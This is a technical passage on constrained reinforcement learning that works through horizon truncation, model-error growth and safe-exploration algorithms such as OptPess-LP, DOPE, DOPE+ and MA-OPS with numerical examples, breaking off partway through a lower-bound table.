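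That estimate still has two errors. One is sampling noise, and the other arises because the pieces start from states that the environments reached under earlier policies, not the current one. Lim and Yoo prove that if the estimate plus an allowance for each error is within budget, the true cost is also within budget with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the second allowance is large enough. In practice a learned model estimates that allowance, so the guarantee may not hold if the model's value is too low.

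For a long-run average, the conversion runs through the discount factor. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average cost per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, show that this differs from the true long-run average by at most 1 − γ times the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can change the total over a long run. They then choose γ from the tolerance. If the final policy may violate the constraint by ε per step, they set

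1 − γ = ε/(16(B + W)),

where W is a bound on the bias span and B is a bound on the expected time before the system settles into the states it keeps revisiting. If the policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, they multiply this by ρ/8, where ρ is a lower bound on the Slater margin per step. With B + W = 20 and ε = 0.1, the effective horizon is 3,200 steps in the first case. With ρ = 0.2, it is 128,000 in the second. The usual γ = 0.99 is far from either.

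### Cutting off an endless run

A learner can't observe an endless run, so it has to stop at some step H and ignore the rest. If every step costs between 0 and 1, the ignored part of the discounted cost is at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ).

Ni and Kamgarpour use this bound in their analysis of the log-barrier method. To keep the truncation error at or below a chosen number e, the learner needs

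H ≥ ln(1/((1 − γ)e)) / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 requires 688 steps and an error of 0.01 requires 917. Each further tenfold reduction in error adds only about 229 steps. Lengthening the effective horizon adds many more. At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.1 requires 9,206 steps.

Truncation error matters for safety because leaving out later costs can only lower the estimate of a policy's cost. Suppose the discounted budget is 2.5 and the learner, stopping at 688 steps, estimates a cost of 2.3. The remaining steps could add as much as 0.1, which reduces the margin from 0.2 to 0.1, less an allowance for sampling noise. With the same estimate at 500 steps, the omitted cost could be as much as 0.66, and the learner could not certify the policy. At 200 steps the omitted cost could be 13.4, more than five times the budget, so even a policy with no observed cost would fail the test. Averaging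 over more runs does not reduce this error, because every run omits the same steps.

Stopping early has the opposite effect if the constraint is a minimum score instead of a maximum cost. Chen and colleagues require a harmlessness score, which is never negative at any step, to stay above a threshold. Stopping early then makes a policy look less safe than it is, which doesn't compromise safety. In Ni and Kamgarpour's formulation, each step can contribute anything from −1 to 1, so the error can go either way. Their algorithm includes this error in a lower confidence bound on the margin and uses that bound to limit the size of each policy update.

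H must also grow as the policy nears the boundary, because the error must stay small compared with the remaining margin. At γ = 0.99, each halving of the margin adds about 69 steps. Gradient estimates need a longer horizon than cost estimates. For an error of 0.1, Chen and colleagues' gradient bound requires about 1,040 steps with its policy-dependent constant set to 1, compared with 688 for the cost.

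### Why model errors grow with the square of the horizon

A longer horizon reduces truncation error but increases the effect of errors in a learned model. Many algorithms estimate the transition probabilities and then compute a policy's cost from the estimates. Suppose that, for every state and action, the estimated distribution of the next state is within α of the true one in total variation distance. Then one can jointly draw a next state from each distribution so that the two states differ with probability at most α.

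Run the true system and the model side by side under the same policy, using such joint draws. They start in the same state and can separate with probability at most α at each step. By step t the probability that they have separated is therefore at most tα. While they are together their expected costs agree, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 per step. The total difference in expected cost over H steps is at most

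α · (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = αH(H − 1)/2.

One factor of H comes from the number of opportunities to separate, and the other from the number of steps that a separation can affect. This result is called the simulation lemma. In the discounted version, the effective horizon replaces H. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

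This growth occurs in the device from the earlier sections. Suppose that after each step the device has a 1 per cent chance of jamming in fast mode for the rest of the episode, and the learner's model omits this fault. Under the model, always choosing slow mode has zero expected cost. The true expected cost is 0.44 over 10 steps, 1.79 over 20 and 36.6 over 100. If the budget is half the number of steps, the error is 9 per cent of the budget in the ten-step task and 73 per cent in the hundred-step task, so a margin that grows only in proportion to the budget would not be enough.

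The quadratic formula gives 49.5 for 100 steps, above the true 36.6, because it counts some separations twice. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove this kind of slack for discounted problems and obtain a bound that is tight, including its constants. Their bound grows sublinearly with the model error, but for small errors it still grows with the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how the model is trained rather than from a better proof.

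A recent algorithm has the square of the horizon directly in its safety margin. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible models of a robot's dynamics and require a policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them. With enough draws, at least one model is likely to be within a distance ζ of the truth. To cover the remaining difference, they tighten the budget by

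ζ · √n · T² · c_max / σ,

where n is the number of state dimensions, c_max the largest cost per step and σ the size of the random noise in the dynamics. For n = 4, c_max = 1, σ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.000001, the tightening is 0.2 for 100 steps and 20 for 1,000 steps. If the budget is 2.5 per 100 steps, the longer task loses 80 per cent of its budget to the margin and the shorter one 8 per cent.

The tightening also has to fit within the margin of a policy that is safe under every model the user initially considers possible. If it doesn't, the user has to choose a smaller ζ, which requires more sampled models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can require a very large number of models, but report that far fewer were enough in their experiments. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it on both of their simulated control tasks.

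These results lead to conflicting advice. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) recommends a modest H to limit model error and a γ close to 1 so that the discounted cost is a cautious substitute for the cost over H steps, but it calls its argument heuristic. The substitute is cautious only if costs continue after step H. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 at each of 100 steps and nothing later, its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 63.4, well below the true 100. When costs stop by step H, no γ below 1 makes the discounted cost a cautious substitute.

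### Hazards beyond the horizon

A fixed horizon gives the agent no reason to avoid harm that happens after the last step. Suppose running a device in fast mode wears out a part, which fails two steps later. A policy for ten-step episodes can then use fast mode in the last two steps without any failure being counted. Resetting the simulator after every episode hides the problem during training. The user can keep counting failures after the task ends, or add a cost to the last state for the damage likely to follow.

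A related problem is that some states are harmless in themselves but have no safe continuation. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 70 metres ahead and the planner simulates two seconds, every simulated path is free of collisions, but a crash is already unavoidable. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses a similar braking task, where the car can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2az, for speed v, braking strength a and distance z. The horizon has to be long enough to include the whole stopping manoeuvre, or the algorithm needs a separate test for states with no safe continuation.

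One way to test whether a state is safe is to compute the lowest expected discounted future cost that any policy can achieve from it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a safety set as the states where this cost is within a given budget, so every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the expected future cost within that budget.

Discounting is less harmful when the question is only whether the agent can reach safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state a value that depends on how soon the agent can safely reach a known safe region, and proves that discounting does not change the set of states from which a given policy succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arrival after 500 steps still has a positive value of 0.0066. But an error of 0.01 in a neural network's estimate would make this value indistinguishable from zero, so the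 result is more useful for exact calculations than for learned estimates.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) changes the constraint itself. It requires the expected discounted cost from the current step onwards to be within a limit after every history that can occur, and the limit may depend on the state. An ordinary budget lets low costs early in a run offset high costs later, and lets low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. This constraint prevents both. It would also rule out the 200 late costs, which total 0.57 when discounted to step 0 but 86.6 when discounted to step 500. The onward cost already exceeds 2.5 at step 148.

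Repeating the discounted constraint at every step even gives a bound on the undiscounted total. Write Vₜ for the expected onward cost at step t. The expected cost of that step is Vₜ − γVₜ₊₁. Adding these differences over T steps, with every Vₜ between 0 and a limit h, gives a total of at most

h · (1 + (1 − γ)(T − 1)).

For h = 2.5, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this total is 27.5, close to the original budget of 25, whereas the single constraint at step 0 allowed 633. Lowering h to 2.27 brings the total below 25. With either value of h, however, the agent may never plan three unit costs in a row, even if it has incurred none before.

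These constraints also make the policy harder to find. Gan and Mandal give an example in which each run starts in one of two states, where the limit on cost from then on is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Both lead to a third state, where a rewarding action has a cost of 1. An agent that considers only its current state must always refuse the action, while one that remembers where it started can take it in the half of runs that began with a limit of 1. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. With memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time by tracking which combinations of future reward and cost are still achievable, though the policy may exceed each limit by a small chosen amount. The algorithm requires a known model, so a learner would still have to add margins for its estimation errors.

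## How does a learner with a known safe policy keep every episode within budget?

When the budget applies to each episode's expected cost, a learner can allow for estimation error by overestimating the cost of every action it has rarely tried. It plays the safe baseline policy until it has enough data to find a better one that still fits the budget. Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL (2020), an early algorithm of this kind, satisfied its constraints with high probability while learning unknown rewards and costs, but it required known transition probabilities, and its regret over T steps grew like T^(3/4). Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP also learns the transitions, and its regret over K episodes grows like √K.

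A small test problem with three states, numbered 1 to 3 and arranged in a circle, illustrates the settings. In each step the agent either moves to the next state, with no cost or reward, or stays, with a cost of 1 and a reward proportional to the state's number. Bura and colleagues use episodes of 6 steps and a budget of 3. They describe the payoff as something to minimise, but then always moving would be optimal and the budget would not matter. The calculations below therefore treat the payoff as a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, as Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) do in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The best safe policy goes to state 3 and stays there for three steps, for a total reward of 3 and a total cost of 3. The baseline is the best policy for a budget of 0.6. Its reward is 0.6 and its margin d is 2.4.

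### OptPess-LP step by step

Write S and A for the numbers of states and actions. Before each episode, OptPess-LP does the following.

1. For every state-action pair at every step, it counts the visits N so far and computes the average observed cost, the average observed reward and the observed frequency of each next state.
2. It computes the confidence width β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). A pair with no visits counts as having one.
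3. It sets the pessimistic cost to the average cost plus (1 + SH)β.
4. It sets the optimistic reward to the average reward plus (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/d)β.
5. It computes the baseline's expected cost from the pessimistic costs and the estimated transitions. If the result is at or above the midpoint between the budget and the baseline's true cost, it plays the baseline.
6. Otherwise it solves the linear program over occupancy measures, using the estimated transitions, the optimistic rewards, the pessimistic costs and the original budget τ, and plays the resulting policy.

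In the test problem, 1 + SH = 19 and the midpoint is 1.8. For a run of 100,000 episodes with δ = 0.01, Z is about 23.6. A pair that the agent has never tried has a pessimistic cost of about 92, although no real step costs more than 1. If the rest of a policy leaves 1.2 of the budget unused, the linear program can give that pair a probability of at most about 1.3 per cent. After 100 visits, the pessimistic cost is about 9 and the permitted probability is ten times as high. The learner therefore tries unfamiliar actions with low probability at first, and increases the probability as data accumulate.

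This tightens the budget by a margin that depends on the policy. The margin is larger for policies that more often visit state-action pairs the learner has rarely tried.

### Why no episode exceeds the budget

As long as all the confidence intervals hold, the pessimistic cost of any policy is at least its true cost.

Two kinds of error could make a policy's estimated cost too low. The average observed cost of a state-action pair may be too low by at most β, and the estimated transitions may lead to lower-cost states than the real ones do. This second error is at most SHβ per step, because there are S possible next states, each estimated probability is off by at most β, and the remaining cost from any state is at most H. The bonus of (1 + SH)β covers both errors. Liu and colleagues add up these one-step errors with the value difference lemma, which writes the gap between a policy's cost in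 the model and its real cost as an expected sum over the steps of an episode.

Every policy that satisfies the pessimistic constraint is therefore safe, and the baseline is safe by assumption. The algorithm plays only these policies. Optimism about rewards doesn't affect safety, because it only changes which of them the learner chooses.

### Why the reward bonus must grow as 1/d

The reward bonus is much larger than the cost bonus (209β versus 19β in the test problem). The extra size makes up for the pessimism, which can exclude the best safe policy π⋆ from the linear program. Without it, the learner might settle on a poorer policy that avoids unfamiliar pairs, and never collect the data needed to show that π⋆ is safe.

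The size of the bonus follows from the mixing argument. Let B be the expected sum of the widths β over an episode of π⋆ in the estimated model. The pessimistic cost of π⋆ exceeds its true cost by at most 2(1 + SH)B. Once the baseline has passed the midpoint test, its own pessimistic cost is at least d/2 below the budget. A mixture of the two therefore fits the pessimistic constraint if it gives π⋆ the weight

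γ = d / (d + 4(1 + SH)B).

The learner chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward, so the proof needs this mixture's optimistic reward to be at least R(π⋆). Even if the baseline earns nothing, this holds if the optimistic reward of π⋆ is at least R(π⋆)/γ, which exceeds R(π⋆) by 4(1 + SH)B·R(π⋆)/d. Since R(π⋆) is at most H, an extra bonus of 4H(1 + SH)β/d at each step is enough. The rest of the bonus, (1 + SH)β, covers the errors in the estimated rewards and transitions.

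With a margin of 0.24 instead of 2.4, the bonus would rise from 209β to 1,919β. The learner would then spend many more episodes on actions that look promising only because it knows little about them, and the regret bound would grow accordingly. Up to constants and logarithms, the widths the learner encounters over K episodes add up to √(SAK) at any one step, and to H√(SAK) over all H steps. Multiplying this sum by a bonus of order SH²/d gives a regret bound of order H³√(S³AK)/d.

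### How long the baseline phase lasts

Until the midpoint test is passed, the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost exceeds its true cost by at least d/2 in every episode. Over n such episodes, the gaps total at least nd/2. But running the baseline collects data on the state-action pairs it visits, so this total grows at most on the order of H²√(S³An). Therefore n is at most of order H⁴S³A/d². When d is above 1, a lower-order term in the proof dominates, and Liu and colleagues' bound scales with 1/d instead of 1/d².

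For the test problem this gives about 29,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. The actual widths are much less favourable. To pass the test, the cost bonuses may add at most 1.2 to the baseline's cost over 6 steps, or 0.2 per step on average. If the cost estimates are exact, this requires

19·√(23.6/N) ≤ 0.2,

so N must be roughly 213,000. An episode adds at most one visit to a pair at a given step, so no pair can have more than 100,000 visits by the end of the run. The learner plays the baseline in every episode and never solves a single linear program. It stays safe, but it loses 2.4 per episode, or 240,000 in total, exactly as if it had learned nothing.

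A longer run helps because the required number of visits grows more slowly than the number of episodes. With a million episodes, the requirement rises only to about 234,000 visits. The learner then runs the baseline for at least that many episodes, and for more if the baseline divides its visits among several pairs.

### What DOPE changes

Bura and colleagues observe that OptPess-LP is too pessimistic to explore, so their algorithm DOPE narrows the confidence widths for transitions, adds a second kind of optimism and drops the midpoint test.

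OptPess-LP allows the same error for every transition probability, however predictable the transition. DOPE uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which makes the main part of the confidence interval's width proportional to √(p(1 − p)/N) for a probability p estimated from N samples. A transition that has always had the same result has p = 1, so this part is zero and only a smaller term proportional to 1/N remains. Even when transitions are random, the square roots of the probabilities of the S next states add up to at most √S, whereas S equal widths add up to S times one width. This reduces the regret by a factor of √S.

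The second change is that DOPE treats every transition model within the confidence widths of the estimated transitions as possible, and chooses the policy and the model together to maximize the optimistic reward. The problem remains a linear program, but its variables now specify the next state as well as the current state and action, so the three-state problem needs 108 variables instead of 36, and the streaming problem needs 8,820 instead of 420.

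Because the program chooses a favourable model, it could pick one in which an unsafe policy appears to stay within budget. The cost bonus must therefore cover the distance between the chosen model and the true one. Bura and colleagues set this part of the bonus to H times the sum of the widths, which is too small for their proof. If the estimated probability is 0.5 with a width of 0.1, the true value may be 0.6 and the chosen one 0.4, a difference of twice the width. This part of the bonus should be 2H times the sum, as Yu and colleagues write it.

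Instead of testing the baseline in every episode, DOPE plays it for a fixed number of episodes at the start, of order S²AH⁴/d². For the test problem this is

9 × 2 × 1,296 / 2.4² = 4,050.

Constants and logarithms again raise the number of visits needed, but less than for OptPess-LP. With the doubled bonus, a total failure probability of 1 per cent and exact cost estimates, about 11,000 visits to each pair that the baseline uses are enough to make the program solvable. Part of the improvement over 213,000 comes from dropping the midpoint test, since OptPess-LP would need only about 53,000 visits if it could use the whole margin. The rest comes from the narrower widths and depends on moves in this problem always succeeding. If every action led to one of two states with equal probability, the same calculation would give about 107,000 visits, again more than the run provides.

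The formula for the baseline phase gives only an order of magnitude, so a user can't get an exact number from it. A simple alternative is to try to solve the linear program before each episode and play the baseline whenever there is no solution. This takes more computing time but is just as safe, because the proof covers every policy that satisfies the pessimistic constraint, however early the learner finds it.

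Checking every episode also avoids a gap that Yu and colleagues found in the analysis of the baseline phase. The analysis assumes that the widths never increase, but new data can make them wider. Suppose a pair has led to the same state 1,000 times and then leads to a different one. With the constants used above, the width for the new state's probability rises from about 0.103 to 0.112. Yu and colleagues repair the proof with a slightly larger bound that depends only on the number of visits, so it is no longer tighter for predictable transitions.

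### How DOPE+ saves a factor of √H

DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, keeps the structure of DOPE but uses a smaller bonus for transition errors. DOPE's analysis allows a transition error at any step to change the remaining cost by up to H. A change that large can happen at one step, but not at every step of the same episode. For example, if the first transition already determines whether the episode's total cost is low or high, later transitions can change it only slightly.

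At each step, the expected remaining cost has a variance over the possible next states. By the law of total variance, these variances are parts of the variance of the whole episode's cost. That cost lies between 0 and H, so the expected sum of the variances over H steps is only of order H², whereas bounding each one separately by H² would give H³. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the corresponding standard deviations then add up to at most order H^1.5 instead of H². This reduces the main part of the bonus by a factor of order √H, and the regret bound falls from H³S√(AK)/d to H^2.5·S√(AK)/d.

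The table compares the bounds on the test problem with K = 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. For comparison, playing the baseline throughout loses 240,000.

| Algorithm | Baseline phase | Test problem | Regret | Test problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A/min(d, d²) | 29,160 episodes | H³√(S³AK)/d | 209,000 |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A/d² | 4,050 episodes | H³S√(AK)/d | 121,000 |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A/d² | 675 episodes | H^2.5·S√(AK)/d | 49,000 |

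If the margin d grows in proportion to the horizon H, the DOPE+ regret bound becomes H^1.5·S√(AK). Even without a constraint, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order H^1.5·√(SAK). With this margin, the DOPE+ bound therefore has the best possible dependence on H and exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of √S.

The improvement holds for very long runs, but the proven constants make DOPE+ unusable on small problems. Its bonus includes a term of at least 10,000·H²S²/N times a squared logarithm. On the test problem, a pair would need more than 3 billion visits before this term alone fit within the baseline margin. Anyone who runs DOPE+ today has to use a smaller bonus than the theorem requires, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

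### What the simulations found

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, which nobody had implemented before, and with OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that may exceed the budget while learning. They averaged results over 20 runs on each of three problems: the three-state circle, media streaming and a shop that reorders stock over seven days. On the circle they also tested AlwaysSafe, a method by Simão and colleagues that avoids violations but has no regret guarantee. They used the published confidence widths without scaling them down.

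DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations on any problem, while OptCMDP kept violating the budget as it learned. However, exploring safely reduced the rewards. OptPess-LP stayed with the baseline for very long stretches, and on the streaming and stock problems its regret was still growing linearly when the runs ended. DOPE's regret also grew linearly at first, but then changed to square-root growth. On the stock problem, this change coincided with the end of the planned baseline phase. OptCMDP had lower regret than both because it did not have to explore safely. Regret grew roughly linearly for both versions of AlwaysSafe.

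The widths predict this long stay with the baseline. In the streaming problem, a baseline that uses a fifth of the budget has a cost of 1 and a margin of 4. For a run of a million episodes, OptPess-LP would need about 34 million visits to each pair before passing its midpoint test. DOPE's formula gives about 551,000 baseline episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bura and colleagues present the regret only in plots, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The main text sets the baseline's budget at 20 per cent of the full budget, but the appendix gives 10 per cent for the circle and the streaming problem. This discrepancy matters little for the circle, where the formula gives a baseline phase of 3,200 episodes at the lower value instead of 4,050.

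More surprisingly, baselines closer to the budget led to somewhat lower regret. Such a baseline earns more, but its margin is smaller, so the learner should have to play it for longer. On the circle, each baseline episode loses exactly the margin d in reward, and the formula gives 23,328/d² episodes, so the total loss in this phase should be 23,328/d, which rises as the margin shrinks. The experiment suggests that the formula is a poor guide to choosing a baseline on problems of this size.

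Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a harder version of the circle. Each action has its usual effect with probability 0.8, and observed rewards and costs are noisy. Each episode has 30 steps and a budget of 18. The baseline is a random policy with an expected cost below 15. Over 200,000 episodes and 5 runs, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither exceeded the budget.

The absence of violations in the experiments with DOPE and DOPE+ shows that the reduced bonuses were large enough for this problem, but it doesn't test the guarantee. With a margin of 3, the formulas give 1.62 million baseline episodes for DOPE and 54,000 for DOPE+. Both algorithms left the baseline phase early enough to be compared, so they must have used much smaller constants than the theory does, but the list of experimental settings does not include them. The plots also leave out the baseline phase, which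 may add more regret than any other part of safe learning, because they begin only once each algorithm's linear program has a solution.

### Large state spaces with linear structure

All three algorithms keep separate counts for every state and solve a linear program that grows with the number of states. This is impractical for a robot with millions of possible states, most of which it will never visit twice. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, extends the approach to linear CMDPs, in which the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in m known features of each state-action pair.

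The features replace the counts. Let φ be the feature vector of a pair, and let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier visits at the same step. The pair's width is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If every pair has its own feature, this is 1/√(1 + N), almost the same as before. If pairs share features, a visit to one also reduces the widths of similar pairs, including those the agent has never seen.

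OPSE-LCMDP also avoids the linear program. It gives each action a score, namely its optimistic reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, and chooses actions at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. This is called a softmax policy. With λ = 0 the learner ignores the constraint, and a large λ makes safety dominate. Kitamura and colleagues state the constraint as a minimum for a total utility, so a policy passes if its pessimistic utility reaches the threshold. The rule for each episode has three cases:

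- if even the largest allowed λ fails the pessimistic test, play the baseline;
- if λ = 0 passes, play that policy;
- otherwise, halve the interval between a failing and a passing λ repeatedly, and play the policy for the passing end.

Since the learner plays only the baseline or a policy that has passed the safety test, every episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of halvings is roughly proportional to the horizon H. For H = 10 and K = 100,000, it would be about 200, ignoring constant factors. An earlier algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues, which did not guarantee safety in every episode, needed computation of order K^H, or 10⁵⁰ in this example.

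The randomness of the softmax policy also reduces the reward somewhat. Lowering the parameter κ reduces this randomness by making the best-scoring action more likely. The total loss from the randomness is at most κKH·ln A, so Kitamura and colleagues shrink κ in proportion to 1/√K, which keeps the loss of order √K.

The trigger for playing the baseline, like the midpoint test, depends on how uncertain the learner is about the baseline. With exact values, increasing λ never makes the softmax policy less safe. This can fail with estimated values, so the proof uses the baseline instead. It shows that the largest λ passes the test whenever the expected sum of the widths along the baseline is at most d/(4C), where C is the multiplier that converts widths into safety margins and is of order mH. The learner therefore plays the baseline only in episodes where this sum is above d/(4C), which means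 it is still uncertain about the baseline.

Such episodes are rare because playing the baseline reduces exactly this uncertainty. By a standard result called the elliptical potential lemma, the sum of the squared widths that the agent meets over a whole run grows only like mH·ln K. An episode that triggers the baseline adds at least d²/(16C²H) to this sum in expectation. Dividing one by the other, with C of order mH, gives at most order

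m³H⁴·ln(KH/δ)/d²

baseline episodes. Going from 100,000 to 10 million episodes makes the logarithm less than half as large again, so the baseline's share of the run shrinks steadily.

This generality requires more baseline episodes on small problems. Treating each of the circle's six state-action pairs as a feature gives m³H⁴/d² = 48,600 baseline episodes before constants and logarithms, twelve times as many as for DOPE. The regret bound, of order √(m⁵H⁸K)/d, also grows faster with the horizon. The generality helps when a few features describe a large system. With five features, 10 steps and a margin of 4, the formula gives about 78,000 baseline episodes regardless of the number of states. However, the guarantee requires the linear description to be exact, and the analysis covers only one constraint.

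### If the baseline's cost is not known exactly

OptPess-LP, like Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, needs only an upper bound on the baseline's cost. The assumed cost affects the midpoint and the size of the reward bonus, but not the safety proof. If the assumed cost is too high, the learner explores with a larger bonus than necessary. If it is too low, the bonus may be too small and the regret guarantee can fail, though every episode remains safe.

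Liu and colleagues also describe how to obtain an upper bound on the baseline's total cost by measurement. The learner plays the baseline repeatedly until its average total cost is at least three confidence widths below the budget. It then uses the average plus one width as the upper bound. If the widths are valid, the gap between this bound and the budget is at least half the true margin. In the test problem, the multiplier in the reward bonus could then rise from 209 to at most 399.

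The width given for this procedure, √(ln(2K/δ)/(kH)) after k episodes, is too small because it shrinks as episodes get longer, although the total cost of a longer episode can vary more. Suppose a baseline for 6-step episodes costs 6 in 40 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its expected cost is 2.4. With a budget of 3, K = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, there is a 21.6 per cent chance that the first three episodes cost nothing. The procedure then stops and reports an upper bound of 0.97, which is below the true expected cost. An error like this is permitted only 1 per cent of the time.

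For totals between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of H√(ln(2K/δ)/(2k)) instead. The procedure then takes up to about 8H²·ln(2K/δ)/d² episodes, or roughly 840 for the three-state problem, compared with 9 under the original formula. Even 840 episodes add little to the total, because the learner has to play the baseline for thousands of episodes anyway and can use the same data for its other estimates.

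## How much reward does a small safety margin cost?

The regret bounds of OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ all grow in proportion to 1/d, so a baseline with a tenth of the margin makes them ten times as large. An algorithm that Zuo and Stradi published in October 2026 avoids most of this increase. It uses the baseline to search for a policy with a wider margin, then explores from that policy. In a long run, its regret depends mainly on the Slater margin ρ, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better.

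### Mixing a candidate with the baseline

The new algorithm builds on S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), which Stradi and colleagues designed for problems where rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes but the probabilities of costs and transitions stay fixed. Regret is then the gap in total reward between the learner and the single safe policy that would have earned the most over all episodes. The reward bonuses of OptPess-LP and DOPE don't help here, because there is no fixed average reward to estimate.

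Before each episode, S-OPS does the following.

1. It chooses a candidate policy by gradually shifting probability towards actions that have earned high rewards. The candidate only has to fit the budget under optimistic cost estimates, so its true cost may be too high.
2. It computes w, a pessimistic bound on the candidate's expected cost, from the upper ends of the confidence intervals for costs and visiting probabilities. This bound never exceeds H.
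3. If w is within the budget τ, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline with probability (w − τ)/(w − β), where β is the baseline's expected cost, and the candidate with the remaining probability.

Suppose w = 7, τ = 5 and β = 1. S-OPS then plays the baseline with probability 2/6 = 1/3. The bound on the expected cost is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 7 = 5, which is exactly the budget, so any lower probability would push the bound over the budget. If there are several budgets, S-OPS computes this probability for each one and uses the largest.

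OptPess-LP and DOPE use pessimistic cost estimates when they choose a policy, whereas S-OPS uses them only for the coin toss. S-OPS can therefore try a promising policy from the first episode, even if that policy would be unsafe on its own.

### Why the regret grows as 1/d

If e is the excess w − τ, the baseline's probability is e/(e + d) and the candidate's is d/(e + d), so S-OPS plays an average of e/d baseline episodes for every candidate episode. With e = 2, that is one baseline episode for every two candidate episodes when d = 4, but 20 baseline episodes for every candidate episode when d = 0.1.

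The excess shrinks as the learner collects data. Since the candidate fits the budget under the optimistic estimates, e is at most the distance between the pessimistic and optimistic estimates of its cost. The sum of these distances over the episodes in which the candidate runs grows like √K. Dividing this sum by d gives the number of baseline episodes, each of which loses at most H in reward. The regret from playing the baseline therefore grows like H√K/d. The rest of the regret, which comes from learning the rewards, also grows no faster than √K/d.

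Stradi and colleagues originally proved a regret bound of order √K/d² for margins below 1. They bounded the baseline's probability by e/d, then summed the excess over all episodes, including those in which the candidate did not run and the learner collected no data on it. For this they used the fact that the candidate always runs with probability at least d/H, which added a factor of H/d. Zuo and Stradi weight the excess by the candidate's probability of running, which avoids this factor. For H = 10 and d = 0.1, their bound is 100 times smaller, although S-OPS explores in the same way as before.

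### Searching for a safer baseline

The 2026 algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), uses its first episodes to search for a policy with a wide safety margin, regardless of reward.

1. The first candidate chooses all actions with equal probability. The learner assumes that it could cost as much as H.
2. The learner mixes the candidate with the baseline by the S-OPS rule until a coin toss selects the candidate. It updates its estimates with the data from that episode.
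3. It finds the policy with the widest margin under optimistic estimates of costs and transitions. If the confidence intervals hold, this optimistic margin is at least ρ.
4. If d is at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and the learner keeps its original baseline.
5. Otherwise the learner computes a pessimistic cost w for the policy it has just found. If τ − w is at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and this policy becomes the new baseline.
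6. If neither test succeeds, the policy becomes the next candidate and the learner returns to step 2.

Either way, the search ends with a baseline whose margin is at least ρ/2. The learner then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes. Without the optimism in step 3, an underestimate of ρ could end the search too early.

MA-OPS skips the search if 2d is at least H, since ρ cannot exceed H. Because costs are never negative, ρ cannot exceed τ either, so a user could also skip the search whenever 2d is at least τ. The device with a budget of 5 and a margin of 4 therefore needs no search. If its baseline instead used fast mode 49 per cent of the time, with a cost of 4.9 and a margin of 0.1, the first candidate would run in only one episode out of 51.

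Despite this slow start, the number of episodes in the search doesn't depend on K. The search continues only while the gap between the optimistic margin and τ − w is above ρ/2. Over n candidate episodes, the gaps add up to at most C√n, where C depends on the size of the problem. So nρ/2 is less than C√n, which means n is less than 4C²/ρ² and the gaps add up to at most 2C²/ρ. Each candidate episode requires an average of at most gap/d baseline episodes, so the search uses on the order of C²/(dρ) baseline episodes.

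MA-OPS does not use data from baseline episodes during the search, which simplifies the proof but can be wasteful. For example, the 49 per cent baseline uses both modes, so its episodes would reveal both costs.

The total regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ). The table compares this with the other bounds for K = 1,000,000, d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

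| Algorithm | Rewards | Regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP and DOPE+ | fixed averages | √K/d + 1/d² | 10,100 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | may change | √K/d² | 100,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | may change | √K/d | 10,000 |
| MA-OPS | may change | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 1,010 |

In the example, the search adds only 10 to the regret of MA-OPS, and the total is about 9,000 lower than the regret of S-OPS. These numbers are theoretical, since neither paper includes simulations.

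### Why no safe algorithm can do better

Zuo and Stradi prove the lower bound with two pairs of small problems. Each problem has one step, a budget of 0.5 and three actions (the baseline, A and B). The problems in a pair differ only in their costs, and the learner doesn't know which one it faces. Where the table lists two costs, they are for the first and second problem respectively.

| Action | Pair 1: reward | Pair 1: mean cost | Pair 2: reward | Pair 2: mean cost |
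|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 − d | 0 | 0.5 − d |
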